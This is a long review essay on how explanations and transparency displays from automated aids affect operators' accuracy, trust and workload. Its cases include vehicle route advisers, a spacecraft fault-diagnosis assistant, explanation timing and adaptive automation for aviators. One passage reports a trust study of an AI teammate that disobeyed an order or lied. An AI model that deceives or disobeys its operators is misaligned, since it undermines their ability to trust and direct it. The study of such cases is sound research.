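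The researchers found no sign that the confidence label and the chart of the Recommender's calculations worked better together than separately. They had expected students to study the chart more carefully when a label such as 60% showed that the Recommender was unsure. Students did spend more time on the doubtful cases, but this did not help them tell good advice from bad.

The students had no other task. Studies that found benefits from graded warnings gave people a second task, and the researchers suggest that operators may depend more on confidence labels when they have less time to check. If so, a label could be more useful aboard a vehicle than it was in this laboratory, but its accuracy would also matter more.

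The label may also have affected trust. The fuller display raised trust ratings in the experiment overall and among students without labels, but had no reliable effect among those with labels. This resembles the levelling-off that Chen, Barnes and colleagues saw when they added uncertainty, but the difference between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance. The problem is harder for a spacecraft crew diagnosing a fault, because there may be several possible causes and no single percentage to report.

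### An error that the operator could see

An explanation can expose a mistake only if something in it looks different when the advice is wrong. In the fuller display in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a symbol missing from the chart, as in the rain example, showed that the Recommender had overlooked a condition, and a wrong number beside a symbol showed that it had miscalculated one. All the bad advice came from these two kinds of mistake, so the display showed a sign of every error.

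The researchers also put harmless mistakes into 10% of the correct recommendations, so that finding an error did not prove a plan was bad. In 100 missions, all 25 bad recommendations and about 7.5 of the 75 good ones contained a visible error, so a student who found every error and rejected each plan that had one would still have been right about 92 times. Yet students rejected no more bad advice with the fuller display than with the simpler one.

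*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* suggests that people may not process the added information thoroughly enough to validate the advice. The display's layout may contribute to this. A chart with a green border around the better vehicle lets people quickly see why the proposal is reasonable. A missing symbol is easy to overlook, and finding it takes a comparison with the map. A student who glances at the chart would then accept good advice faster and more often without catching any more mistakes, which matches the results.

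The display still improved average accuracy. When an aid is right three times in four, most chances for error involve good advice, so a display that stops people from rejecting good advice will raise their score. But it doesn't protect them when the aid is wrong. If those are the cases that lose vehicles, higher average accuracy is weak evidence of safety.

Tatasciore, Loft and their colleagues have found this pattern repeatedly in vehicle tasks. Greater transparency made people better at telling good advice from bad, but more because they accepted good advice than because they rejected bad advice. It also made them more inclined to agree with the advice. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also describes a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency increased automation bias. Participants rejected less of the bad advice and became less able to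 tell good advice from bad.

The operator's expectations also matter. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants learned before each block how reliable the aid would be. Higher transparency helped them accept good advice and reject bad advice from the less reliable aid, but it did not stop them from accepting bad advice from the more reliable one. They may have examined the more reliable aid's explanations less closely because they expected its advice to be right. If so, the more operators trust a machine, the less an explanation may help them catch its mistakes.

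Risk can have the opposite effect. Participants in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* paid for more checks on riskier decisions. An explanation may therefore be more useful in a dangerous situation than a low-stakes laboratory task suggests, if the operator recognises the danger and has time to act on it.

### Other tasks and other people

In the first RoboLeader experiment, longer explanations didn't distract participants supervising a convoy from spotting targets on the camera feeds. Every group spotted about 45 targets, and participants who were given the reason for a recommendation raised fewer false alarms than those who weren't (16.4 compared with 20.8).

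The time-stamp group did better only at answering questions about what the convoy had just passed. Wright and colleagues thought these participants had shifted their attention from the route decisions to their surroundings. If so, their complacency was partly a way of dividing limited attention. A crew might prefer that division when a wrong turn does less harm than a missed threat. Here the benefit was small, because they found no more targets than the other participants.

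Individual differences affected who could use the reasons. In the first experiment, people who scored well on mentally rotating cubes made better route decisions than low scorers, but only when they saw the reason without the time stamp. In the second experiment, participants with less working memory accepted more bad advice, although working memory explained only about 8% of the variation between people. Wright and colleagues tested many such relationships in samples of 60, so some could have appeared by chance.

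Participants in both RoboLeader experiments had about an hour and a half of training, and the students in the vehicle experiment had 20 practice missions. Experts know more about what a sensible plan looks like, so they can check a reason against much more than the icons on the screen. They may also need fewer reasons. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites studies with experts in more realistic work, including nuclear power plant control and ship navigation, and reports that these studies generally found better performance with transparency. The benefits are therefore less likely to be limited to students. These findings don't show whether experts gain mainly by rejecting bad advice or, like the students, by accepting more good advice.

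### The average effect and the idea of a best level

On average, the results favour transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews by Bhaskara and colleagues (2020), van de Merwe and colleagues (2022) and Sargent and colleagues (2023) as evidence that more transparency can improve the use of automation without slowing decisions or raising perceived workload. The experiments on vehicle control mostly support this. When Chen and colleagues proposed the SAT model, they expected extra information to add to workload, but in these tasks it generally has not.

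However, an average is a weak guide to any particular display. Researchers design transparency differently for each kind of work, so the reviews combine charts, sentences, forecasts and lists of reasons. They also combine different measures of success, so an experiment in which people accept more good advice counts in favour of transparency even if they catch no more errors. The average supports giving operators some insight into a machine's reasoning, but not adding whatever information is available.

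The RoboLeader results have encouraged the idea that accuracy rises with detail up to a middle level and then falls. Wright and colleagues predicted this curve before their first experiment, by analogy with how performance changes under stress, and the number of wrong acceptances fit the prediction. That deserves more weight than a pattern noticed afterwards. But they also predicted that trust would peak at the middle level, and it was lowest there. In their second experiment, accuracy was flat across levels of detail, and Mercado and colleagues found that performance kept rising up to the highest level they tested.

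The highest levels in these studies also differ. RoboLeader's time stamp described the evidence for a proposal, so under the SAT model it was additional level 2 information, and none of RoboLeader's messages contained a forecast. The vehicle experiment added reasons and projected outcomes together, so it had no middle level to test. A middle level that works best in one experiment could correspond to the top level in another, or to none of its levels.

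Adding information cumulatively also leaves many displays untested. Reasons, a forecast and uncertainty can be added to a proposal in eight combinations, counting none of them, but adding them one at a time in a fixed order tests only four. It never tests a forecast without reasons, which Chen and colleagues thought might suit an operator under time pressure. If accuracy falls at the last step, researchers can't tell whether the cause is the total amount of information or the last item added.

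To separate these causes, researchers could vary length and usefulness independently. For RoboLeader, one group could see the time stamp and another an equally short note giving the time of command's latest message about the same hazard. If the time stamp did harm by adding clutter, the note should too. If the time stamp did harm because it was ambiguous, the note should help, because participants could immediately see whether command's information was newer than RoboLeader's. A third group could see a long explanation containing the same fact, to measure the effect of the extra reading.

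Designers can choose better details without waiting for such an experiment by checking, for each of the aid's past mistakes, which item on the screen would have looked different if the advice had been right. The rain symbol would have looked different, but students often missed it, so designers would next need to make its absence more obvious, perhaps by marking any condition on the map that the calculation left out.

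## Explaining uncertain diagnoses to a spacecraft crew

The operator in the vehicle task chose between two plans, but a spacecraft crew responding to an alarm may have to consider several possible causes, each with its own repair, while the people who know the equipment best are on Earth.

On 14 January 2015, an alarm aboard the International Space Station indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the cabin from the cooling system. Software shut off ventilation, and the crew isolated themselves in the Russian segment. Flight controllers on the ground noticed that the other signs of a leak were missing and traced the alarm to a false indication from a unit that handles the station's data. Restarting the unit cleared the fault, and air measurements found no ammonia. Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher (2026), in *Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent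 Anomaly Triage*, use this false alarm to work out how a crew on the way to Mars could handle a similar one without the controllers' help.

### Why the adviser has to be on board

A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and up to 22 minutes to reach Mars (Wu and Vera, 2019, *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*). A crew near Mars could therefore wait 44 minutes for a reply even if controllers answered at once. Diagnosis usually takes several exchanges, because engineers suggest a cause, test it and then suggest another. At that delay, three exchanges would take more than two hours.

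The crew would also lose a great deal of expertise. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues, in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*, count more than 80 specialists who monitor the station's data from the ground each day, with over 600 years of combined experience. The astronauts typically can't see most of that data because nobody expects them to monitor it. Wu and Vera assume a deep-space crew of four.

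Urgent faults are common enough to plan for. Buckland and colleagues report that the ISS has averaged 1.7 faults a year that needed immediate diagnosis by ground experts, and three or four a year while the station was new. A three-year mission would have about five such faults at the average rate and nine to twelve at the early rate. Astronauts on 10 of the 11 crewed Apollo missions relied heavily on mission control's expertise to deal with a significant fault.

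*When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, a 2025 NASA presentation by Wu, describes how five thrusters failed as Boeing's Starliner capsule approached the ISS in June 2024. After the fourth failure, the astronaut Butch Wilmore could not fully control the vehicle. Controllers analysed the failures as they happened, and the teams recovered four of the five thrusters before docking. A crew near Mars would have to do that analysis on board.

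Wu and Vera are mainly concerned with faults that affect a critical system, have uncertain consequences and have no established response. An onboard adviser is less useful for some other faults, because a crew can follow a practised drill in a well-understood emergency and can wait for help from the ground if a problem develops slowly enough.

The first action may not need an explanation. In Lopez-Francos and colleagues' version of the ammonia alarm, software isolates the ventilation and the crew move to a safe area before anyone discusses the cause. The crew may then have minutes instead of seconds to study a diagnosis, which could allow a longer explanation.

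### From a reading to a procedure

*Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Treatment in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Dutta, Balcells-Quintana and colleagues, 2020) described an assistant under development for crews who cannot get immediate help from mission control. A team at Texas A&M University led by the aerospace engineer Daniel Selva developed the assistant, called Daphne-AT or Daphne. It works on faults in life support, the equipment that keeps the cabin air breathable.

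Daphne continuously receives readings, such as oxygen and carbon dioxide concentrations, and compares them with their normal ranges. If the oxygen level drops too low, Daphne alerts the crew. It then uses logical rules and data to propose what might have caused the drop, and gives the crew a procedure for fixing it. The astronauts decide whether to accept the diagnosis, and they carry out the procedure.

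The crew can also question the assistant, Daphne, which had a working question-answering system by 2021. Selva (2021), in *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, still described its explanations as relatively unsophisticated. The team later gave it two forms of explanation. The Basic form rates how likely a diagnosis is in words, while the Advanced form gives numbers and a detailed justification.

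The invented displays below show how these forms might look when carbon dioxide is rising in the cabin. The equipment that removes the gas could have a blocked filter or a valve stuck open, and each fault needs a different repair. The percentages add up to slightly less than 100 because there could be other causes.

| Form | Close diagnosis | Clear diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Blocked filter: likely. Stuck valve: possible. | Blocked filter: very likely. Stuck valve: unlikely. |
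| Advanced | Blocked filter: 55%. Stuck valve: 40%. The rise in carbon dioxide fits either fault, and there is no recent airflow reading. | Blocked filter: 95%. Stuck valve: 3%. The filter is two months overdue for cleaning, and the valve's sensor reads "closed". |

Both forms put the filter first. Only the Advanced form shows clearly how close the two causes are, because one astronaut may take "likely" in the Basic form to mean 55% and another 80%. The Advanced form also shows which measurement is missing.

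### What explanations changed

*Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2022) compared two sessions in which participants dealt with simulated spacecraft faults. In one, an AI assistant gave only its diagnosis and recommendation, and in the other it also explained the diagnosis. The researchers measured performance, trust, workload and situation awareness.

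Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, made the same comparison with 30 people, each randomly assigned to an assistant with high, medium or low accuracy. Performance, measured by the number of correct diagnoses and the time taken, was better in the sessions with explanations. Participants also reported more trust, better situation awareness and more confidence in their answers.

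The assistant's accuracy affected performance, workload and confidence, but had no significant effect on trust. Trust may therefore have been poorly calibrated, because explanations may have raised it as much for an inaccurate assistant as for an accurate one.

However, the design made it hard to detect a difference in trust between accuracy levels. Each participant worked with an assistant at only one level of accuracy, so they could not compare it with a better or worse one. With ten people in each group, a study can reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations. The comparison between sessions with and without explanations was more sensitive because all 30 people took part in both.

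The next experiment, reported in Dutta, Josan and colleagues' *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (2026), tested explanations when the diagnosis itself was uncertain. Each participant had one session with Basic explanations and one with Advanced explanations, both with a balanced set of high- and low-uncertainty faults. Results were significantly worse under high uncertainty across the measures, including performance, trust in Daphne, reliance on its recommendations, satisfaction and confidence. Advanced explanations improved performance most when uncertainty was high.

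The drop in performance is unsurprising, because a participant who always follows Daphne's leading diagnosis will be wrong almost half the time if that diagnosis has a 55% chance of being right. Lower trust and reliance could be a good sign if participants rejected mainly the wrong diagnoses.

It's less clear why the Advanced form helped, because it added both numbers and justifications. The justifications may have mattered more, because confidence labels didn't help students in the vehicle experiment tell good advice from bad, while a short reason did help in the first RoboLeader experiment. Researchers could test this with two more displays, one with numbers but no justification and another with a justification but only verbal likelihoods.

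### Two diagnoses, two useful facts

The carbon dioxide example suggests why a detailed explanation may help more when the possible causes are almost equally likely. Suppose airflow through the equipment is low in 90% of cases with a blocked filter but in only 10% of cases with a stuck valve, and a crew member can measure the airflow in ten minutes.

In the close case, the filter starts with a 55% chance of being at fault and the valve with a 40% chance. If the airflow is normal, multiplying the filter's chance by 0.1 and the valve's by 0.9 gives a ratio of 5.5 to 36. Ignoring other causes, the valve is now about 87% likely to be at fault, so the crew should repair it instead of the filter.

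In the clear case, the same reading changes the odds from 95:3 to 9.5:2.7. The filter is still about 78% likely to be the cause, so the crew should repair it first anyway.

In the close case, the crew's best choice without measuring the airflow would be right 55% of the time. Measuring it and acting on the result would raise that to 85.5% (0.55 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.9). In the clear case, the crew would be right 95% of the time with or without the measurement, because neither reading would change their choice of repair. A note that the airflow reading is missing is therefore very useful in the close case but almost useless in the clear one.

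The crew might still change their plan in the clear case if they learned more about the consequences. Suppose that opening the filter housing while the valve is stuck open would vent cabin air, an accident as bad as losing 200 hours of work. A 3% chance of that accident is an expected loss of six hours. If the crew can prevent it by spending ten minutes closing a backup valve by hand, they should do so before touching the filter. At 3%, the precaution is worth taking for any accident as bad as losing more than about five and a half hours of work.

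An explanation that only defends the leading diagnosis could omit this danger because the stuck valve is so unlikely. Lopez-Francos and colleagues address the same problem in the ammonia scenario. The crew have noticed no irritation or haze, which makes a real leak less likely, but the ventilation stays isolated because a leak would be so dangerous.

These calculations also depend on the percentages being accurate. A system's likelihood scores may not match how often its diagnoses are right, and real faults are too rare to check this quickly. If an assistant always gave its leading cause a 55% likelihood, ten years at the ISS rate would bring about 17 urgent faults, enough to measure its accuracy only to within about 24 percentage points. The crew couldn't tell from this record whether the assistant's true accuracy was 40% or 70%.

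Designers can simulate many more faults, but only ones that somebody has thought of. Wu and Vera concluded in 2019 that existing intelligent systems could solve only problems similar to earlier ones. Some newer systems have a related weakness. UC Davis' *AI-Enabled Decision Support for EVA Operations* describes a test of AI models on more than 600 tasks based on NASA spacewalks. The models were good at finding the right procedure but much worse at planning several steps ahead and handling contingencies. A diagnostic display should therefore leave some probability for a cause that isn't on its list. Otherwise, the probabilities of two familiar faults can add up to 100% when neither is the cause.

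### Evidence from the crew

Astronauts often know things that sensors don't record, such as a strange noise or equipment they moved that morning. Dutta (2022), in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment*, planned to let the virtual assistant Daphne combine information from the crew with its sensor data to offer better diagnoses. An explanation can help by showing the crew which observations would be useful.

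Lopez-Francos and colleagues design their system around such questions. For the ammonia alarm, it ranks three possibilities: a real leak, a false indication, and another fault in the temperature control system. It asks the crew what they noticed before they left the module, which they can answer without going back in. It then sends a robot to the suspected leak with a camera, a thermal imager and an ammonia sensor. When the robot finds no ammonia and other diagnostics show a problem in the data unit, the system ranks a false indication first and tells the crew which observations changed the ranking.

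The record keeps a negative measurement separate from a failed or missing one. Otherwise, "no ammonia detected" could mean either that the sensor found none or that the robot never reached the place. Even a successful measurement there doesn't prove that the rest of the cabin is safe. The assistant also has more freedom to gather evidence than to act. It may request an inspection, but the crew must approve the restart of the data unit, and an independent air measurement must follow before they return.

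The researchers ran the full sequence with a tabletop robot as the crew's interface and a wheeled robot that drove to a mock-up of the equipment. They simulated the ammonia reading. The run showed that the parts work together, but the researchers haven't yet tested whether the system helps people diagnose faults.

### The explanation people prefer

Asking astronauts which display they like may not reveal which one helps them most. People often favour numerical probabilities because they look precise, but the numbers can be hard to interpret. A visual display may be less popular but easier to understand. Wang and colleagues found a similar conflict with smartwatch recommendations.

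It's useful to measure preference alongside performance. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a study of how the type of explanation affects performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference in a simulator where the situation keeps changing. If a crew preferred the display that led to worse diagnoses, a designer would have good reason to overrule them, or at least to find out what they liked about it. But preference still matters on a long mission, since astronauts may stop opening explanations they find tiresome.

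### From students to astronauts

Experienced people may gain less from an assistant than students do. Josan, Dutta and Abbott asked 12 participants to resolve five simulated faults with the Daphne assistant and five without it. Participants resolved more faults in less time with Daphne. Texas A&M Engineering adds that the participants were graduate students at the university, that their workload fell, and that their situation awareness didn't change significantly.

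The team then tested Daphne in HERA, a habitat at NASA's Johnson Space Center where crews live in isolation to simulate a space mission. Eight crews of four, which included NASA engineers and pilots, stayed for 45 days each. In HERA, the assistant had no significant effect on how long crews took to resolve faults. Selva attributed part of the difference to training and experience, since the professionals had spent more time with the assistant and had seen more of the faults.

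Because the set of simulated faults is limited, people in a long study may learn to recognise them. They then need a diagnosis less, which makes any benefit from the assistant harder to detect. A real crew could meet a fault that none of them had seen before, and an assistant might help most then, if it can diagnose the fault. These studies compared having Daphne with not having it. They didn't test whether professionals benefit from Advanced explanations as participants in the uncertainty experiment did.

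Opinions of a system may also change with experience. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, students expected AI to affect their work more than experienced controllers did, and less experienced operators were more willing to use it. More than 70% of the participants in Daphne's first laboratory test considered it reliable and trustworthy (Josan, 2022, *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*), but astronauts might rate it lower.

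However, comparing students with today's astronauts may exaggerate the gap between students and a Mars crew. Wu reports that astronauts now train about ten months for each month in space. At that ratio, a mission of two and a half years would require 25 years of training. Flight operations experts think planners should consider at most two years for a Mars crew, so its members would probably know less about each system, relative to the length of their mission, than ISS astronauts do. They would still have much more preparation than a student in a laboratory.

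The simulated faults also need to be realistic. Wu lists four features of a realistic fault: it affects a critical system, its cause isn't immediately obvious, time is short, and the early information is imperfect. The high-uncertainty cases in the Daphne experiment include some of this difficulty. But participants lose a point for repairing the wrong part, which doesn't reproduce the risk that an astronaut may use up the only spare.

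## When to explain during a mission

A spacecraft crew with a slow-moving fault can often choose when to read a diagnosis, but a pilot supervising an automated system usually can't, because the system may act within seconds while the pilot is busy with something else. The system's designer therefore has to decide in advance when explanations will appear.

*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines the timing of an explanation by comparing t_E, when the system gives the explanation, with t_X, when the event it explains occurs. If t_E comes first, the operator may be able to stop a wrong action, provided the explanation leaves enough time to check it and cancel the action.

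Designers can also keep the information on screen all the time or wait for the operator to ask for it.

| Timing | Main cost | Errors it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous display | Repeated glances throughout the mission | Any error the display reveals, if the operator looks in time |
| Before the act | Attention while the deadline approaches | Letting a wrong action go ahead |
| Just after the act | An interruption to the next task | Undoing a correct action, leaving a wrong one in place, or repeating it |
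| On request | The effort of asking, and a wait for the answer | Errors the operator already suspects |

An explanation just after the machine acts can matter a great deal in an emergency. Suppose a collision-avoidance system turns an aircraft sharply, and the pilot, who hasn't seen the other aircraft, starts to turn back. A voice message such as "Traffic on the right" could keep the pilot from undoing a correct manoeuvre.

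*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) discusses similar trade-offs for AI systems that carry out multi-step plans. Explanations beforehand can help people plan but may overload them. Explanations during the plan let people intervene but split their attention, and explanations afterwards support accountability but can't prevent harm. These are arguments rather than experimental results. But an explanation given after one step may still help prevent harm in later steps. A convoy commander who learns that an outdated report caused the last detour can check the next proposal more carefully.

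Explanations on request save time, but the operator has to know when to ask. Suppose a decision aid makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them wrong. Reading an explanation takes 4 seconds and reveals the error in three out of four wrong recommendations. An operator who reads all 100 explanations spends 400 seconds and catches 15 errors. Another operator asks only when a recommendation seems odd, which happens with 12 of the wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. This operator spends 88 seconds and catches 9 errors.

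Reading everything therefore takes 52 extra seconds for each additional error caught. By the earlier rule for showing or postponing an explanation, that could be worthwhile if an error may lose a vehicle, but not if it only wastes some fuel. The comparison also assumes that people read what is on the screen. If the first operator reads only half the explanations, chosen at random, they can be expected to catch 7.5 errors in 200 seconds, which is worse than asking.

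### Before or after the machine acts

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) compared explanations given before and after an automated car acted. The 32 participants sat in a driving simulator while the car did all the driving. Each person took four drives of 6 to 8 minutes, and each drive had three unexpected events, such as an approaching police car or a blocked road.

On one drive, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained its actions 7 seconds in advance, with spoken messages such as "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, it explained within a second of acting. On the fourth, it announced what it planned to do and asked for permission 7 seconds later.

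Participants rated their trust significantly higher when the car explained its actions in advance than on any of the other three drives. Explanations alone didn't reliably raise trust, since the average rating for the drives with explanations before and after the car acted did not differ significantly from the rating without explanations. Workload and anxiety also didn't differ reliably between the drives.

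Participants rated their trust lower when the car asked permission than when it only explained in advance, and they considered it less intelligent. But when they ranked the four drives by trust, these two came out about equal. Participants could stop a wrong action only when the car asked permission, because Du and colleagues had told them not to take over the driving.

The car always acted reasonably, so nobody needed to stop it. The study therefore can't show whether an explanation in advance helps people notice a mistake. It measured trust in a car that drove well, and people might have placed much of the same trust in a car that drove badly but used the same confident voice.

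An advance message both warns people that the car is about to slow down and tells them why. The warning alone may have raised trust by making the car's movements less surprising. Researchers could test this by adding a drive on which the car said only "Slowing down."

The events also differed between the drives. The car explained in advance that it was slowing for an oversized vehicle, but explained only afterwards that it had changed lanes because a truck had stopped abruptly. The abrupt stop may have been more alarming regardless of when the car explained it, so the events themselves could account for part of the difference in trust.

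Explaining an action afterward may still help people understand the system. Du and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which a car explained why it had asked the driver to take over. The explanation didn't significantly increase trust, but people felt they understood the system and its reasons better.

When the machine is wrong, giving advice earlier can make people more likely to follow it. In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026), people who received a misleading cue from a fast AI assistant tended to follow it blindly. With a slower assistant, they had time to form an accurate picture of the scene first, and then hesitated when the cue contradicted it. The experiment varied the timing of advice, not of explanations, but a persuasive explanation could plausibly have a similar effect if it arrives before the operator has looked at the situation. Participants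 in Swaroop and colleagues' study also followed bad advice less often when they answered before seeing it, although they took longer.

### Offering an explanation or waiting for a question

Chiou, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Human–Robot Teaming*, compared automatic explanations with explanations on request in a search and rescue task in the video game Minecraft. A person working with the researchers played a remote robot. In some teams, the robot explained whenever it departed from the plan, while in others it explained only if the participant asked. A third group also had to ask, but had received implicit training to seek information from the robot. In the remaining teams, the robot acknowledged requests but never explained.

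The training led to more communication than automatic explanations did, but it didn't improve team performance or shared situation awareness. Both were best when the robot gave a moderate level of explanation and offered information without being asked. Chiou and colleagues concluded that robots should communicate in ways that reduce the effort of communicating, especially when time is short.

Relying only on operators to request explanations has a drawback. To ask a useful question, an operator has to notice that something has changed, work out what to ask and find time to ask it. A robot that departs from the plan already has the information the operator lacks.

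The robot also gave automatic explanations only when it departed from the plan. An operator who expects the robot in one corridor and finds it in another has an outdated mental model, so an explanation is likely to be useful at that moment. If the robot is following the agreed route, explaining every turn would take up the operator's attention and give them little new information.

What a machine did affects how people respond to its explanation. In an online experiment with 156 participants, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024), in *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, found that explanations helped trust in an AI teammate that had disobeyed an order but hurt trust in one that had lied. Lower trust may be the right response to learning why a teammate lied. The experiment concerned which actions an AI should explain, so it doesn't show whether explaining earlier or later would have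 been better.

### How adaptive automation works

An explanation at a fixed moment may reach the operator at a bad time. Adaptive automation addresses a related problem by changing how much work the operator has. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, describe it as a repeating sequence of three steps:

1. **Monitor.** The system collects signals from the operator, such as heart rate, pupil size and eye movements, along with information about the task.
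2. **Estimate.** A model uses these signals to estimate the operator's state, such as how high the workload is.
3. **Adapt.** If the estimate is too high, the system takes over a task or suggests doing so. If it is too low, the system returns a task to keep the operator involved.

Suppose a controller takes over a task when estimated workload rises above 28 units and gives one back when it falls below 15. A pilot's workload reaches 30. Taking over the radio would remove 8 units and taking over the steering would remove 5, so the controller takes the radio and workload falls to 22. It gives the radio back only after workload has dropped below 15, so the pilot's workload is then below 23.

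The gap between the two thresholds helps prevent control of the radio from passing back and forth. If the controller used 28 for both, it could return the radio as soon as workload fell to 22. That would raise the pilot's workload back to 30, and the controller would take the radio again. This could happen several times a minute, and the pilot would have to notice each change.

The estimate is currently the weakest part of the sequence. Physiological signals are noisy and vary between people and situations, and a model trained on one group of operators may work poorly for another. Even with a perfect estimate, the system would have to choose which task to take and for how long. It would also have to choose whether to tell the operator the reason for each transfer, and whether to ask first.

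### Twenty-four aviators and four tasks

Vogl and colleagues tested these two choices at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, in a study that they reported in November 2025. The participants were 24 qualified Army aviators with an average of about 2,590 flight hours. They used a desktop simulation called the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, which requires people to do four jobs at once:

- switch off warning lights within five seconds
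- answer radio calls addressed to them
- keep a moving circle on a target with a joystick
- manage the fuel in two tanks

Automation could take over any of the four tasks. The researchers set it to score about 80% on three of them and 85% on the joystick task, so handing over all four wasn't always the best choice.

The system estimated the pilots' workload by looking up a score for the tasks they were doing. The researchers had calculated these scores beforehand with a computer model, one for each of 192 combinations of tasks. Two pilots doing the same tasks would get the same estimate even if one was relaxed and the other was struggling. The researchers did record heart activity, pupil size and eye movements, but only to analyse the results.

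The transparent display had an extra panel showing pilots their estimated workload and the thresholds for handing over tasks. It also let them change some of the system's decision settings. The opaque display showed only the switches for automating each task. With voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest a transfer and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handover, the system made the transfer itself and the pilot couldn't reverse it.

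Each pilot worked for 10 minutes under each of the four combinations. The simulation stopped occasionally so the pilot could answer questions about the current situation, what it meant and what would happen next. The pilots also rated their workload and trust.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparency increased workload (p = .002) and had no reliable effect on trust (p = .098). The handover method had no reliable effect on workload (p = .205), but the combined trust measures were better when handover was voluntary (p = .002). They recommended opaque displays with voluntary handover as the default.

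The averages in their table support a different conclusion. Vogl and colleagues reversed the signs of the performance scores so that higher values would always mean higher workload, and of the looking times so that higher values would mean more trust. The version below removes those minus signs, so higher performance scores are better, and the last row shows the share of looking time pilots spent on the fuel task while it was automated.

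| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning lights | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Radio calls | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Understanding the situation (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Predicting what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
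| Trust in the automation's performance (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.24 |
| Looking at the automated fuel task (%) | 18.0 | 12.4 | 33.3 | 13.6 |

### Did transparency raise workload?

The p value of .002 comes from a combined analysis of ten measures, including ratings, physiology, task scores and the model's workload estimate. When Vogl and colleagues tested the measures separately, only multitasking efficiency and the warning-light score differed reliably between the displays. They write that transparency made both worse, but in their table both are better with the transparent display.

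The pilots rated their workload almost the same with both displays, averaging 61.4 out of 100 with the opaque one and 61.0 with the transparent one. Their pupils, which tend to widen with mental effort, widened less with the transparent display (5.6% compared with 9.3%), but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

The combined analysis could have gotten the direction of the result wrong. Vogl and colleagues first converted the ten measures into principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original scores. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so researchers have to check it against the original measures to know whether a high value means more workload or less. The researchers may also have read the reversed scores as ordinary ones. Either mistake would reverse the conclusion without changing the p value.

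The report is also inconsistent about prediction. Its summary and discussion state that prediction was better with the opaque display, but the average scores in the table are 0.63 with the transparent display and 0.29 with the opaque one. The conclusion also describes transparency as supporting prediction. Swapped column labels can't explain all the discrepancies, because exchanging "opaque" and "transparent" would bring multitasking, warning lights and prediction into line with the discussion but reverse the result for understanding, which currently agrees with it.

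The difference in prediction was one of the largest in the study, so its direction matters. If the display more than doubled pilots' ability to anticipate events, it could be worth some extra workload. That improvement would also fit the purpose of the panel, which included a forecast of workload for the next five seconds. But one of the prediction questions was how long it would be until the next workload rating, which is very different from predicting where another aircraft will be.

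### What voluntary handover improved

The evidence for voluntary handover is more consistent. The pilots' understanding of the situation averaged 0.84 with voluntary handover and 0.64 when the system forced the transfers. They also handled radio calls much better when handover was voluntary. Both differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Memory may explain part of the first result. For one question, pilots had to say which tasks the system had automated during the previous round, and they would naturally remember more about transfers they had made themselves. That knowledge is useful in a cockpit, but it doesn't mean they understood everything else better.

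The trust result depends mainly on where pilots looked. Vogl and colleagues took it as a sign of trust when pilots looked less at an automated task. The only individual trust measure that differed reliably was the time spent looking at the fuel task while the system controlled it, which was 13% with voluntary handover and 26% with forced handover. The pilots' trust ratings didn't differ reliably.

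Looking away could equally be a sign of complacency, since the automation was only about 80% accurate. During forced handover, the system could return the fuel task at any moment, so a pilot who kept watching it may have been preparing to take over rather than distrusting the automation.

Vogl and colleagues describe the pilots' reliance under voluntary handover as better calibrated. To test that, they would have needed to vary the automation's reliability and see whether pilots adjusted, but they kept it the same in all four conditions.

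The limitations the researchers list include the small sample, the short exposure to the system and the use of only two levels for each design choice. The sample may also have had too few mid-career aviators. Because a laboratory task lacks the motion, stress and stakes of a real flight, they recommend tests in better simulators and then in aircraft. These cautions are sensible, but a larger sample wouldn't settle whether looking away means trust or complacency.

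### Should displays be opaque by default?

Vogl and colleagues advise designers to use opaque displays in demanding phases of flight and to keep transparency for training, rehearsal or when the pilot asks for it. One good reason is the time that reading takes. A pilot who glances at a panel for one second in every ten spends one minute of a ten-minute block looking at it. If a warning light requires a response within five seconds and comes on as the pilot starts a four-second reading, the pilot has one second left to respond after finishing.

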